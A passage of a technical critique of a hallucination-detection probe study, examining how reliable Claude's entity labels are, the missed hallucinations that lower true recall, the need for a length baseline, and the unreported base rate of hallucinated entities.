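| Label errors | 84% agreement with a person on 50 entities; 80.6% of planted errors found; 15.8% of unchanged entities wrongly marked |

The agreement figure is only a rough check because its interval runs from 71% to 92%. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4 relabel 224 answers, which changed the probes' AUROC by only about 0.01. However, two models from the same company may make the same mistakes.

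The labelling rule counts an entity as hallucinated when Claude can't verify it, so some true but obscure facts must be mislabelled as hallucinations.

Claude correctly labelled every planted error that it listed as an entity, but it never listed the other 175. The test scores only listed entities, so it leaves out hallucinations like those. If Claude overlooks the same share of hallucinations in ordinary answers, and the probe catches none of the ones it overlooks, true recall would be about 0.58.

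A length baseline would be especially useful here because entity length may predict the label. Most entities are short, with a median of five tokens, but the researchers found that long ones often arise when Claude marks a whole phrase because it asserts a false relationship. A longer entity also gives the probe more tokens over which to take its highest score.

The missing base rate matters even though readers can calculate precision without it. Suppose Claude wrongly marked 15.8% of the true entities in the test as hallucinated, as in the audit, and the probe's errors were unrelated to Claude's. Then even a detector that ranked every real hallucination first could reach a recall of 0.723 at this false positive rate only if at least 26% of the entities were really hallucinated. The share could be that high, because the prompts push the model to supply details. Claude may also have made fewer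 mistakes on these answers than in the audit, or the probe may have learned to repeat some of Claude's mistakes, since it was trained on Claude's labels. Reporting the share of test entities that Claude marked as hallucinated would help readers choose between these explanations and would add only one column to the results table.
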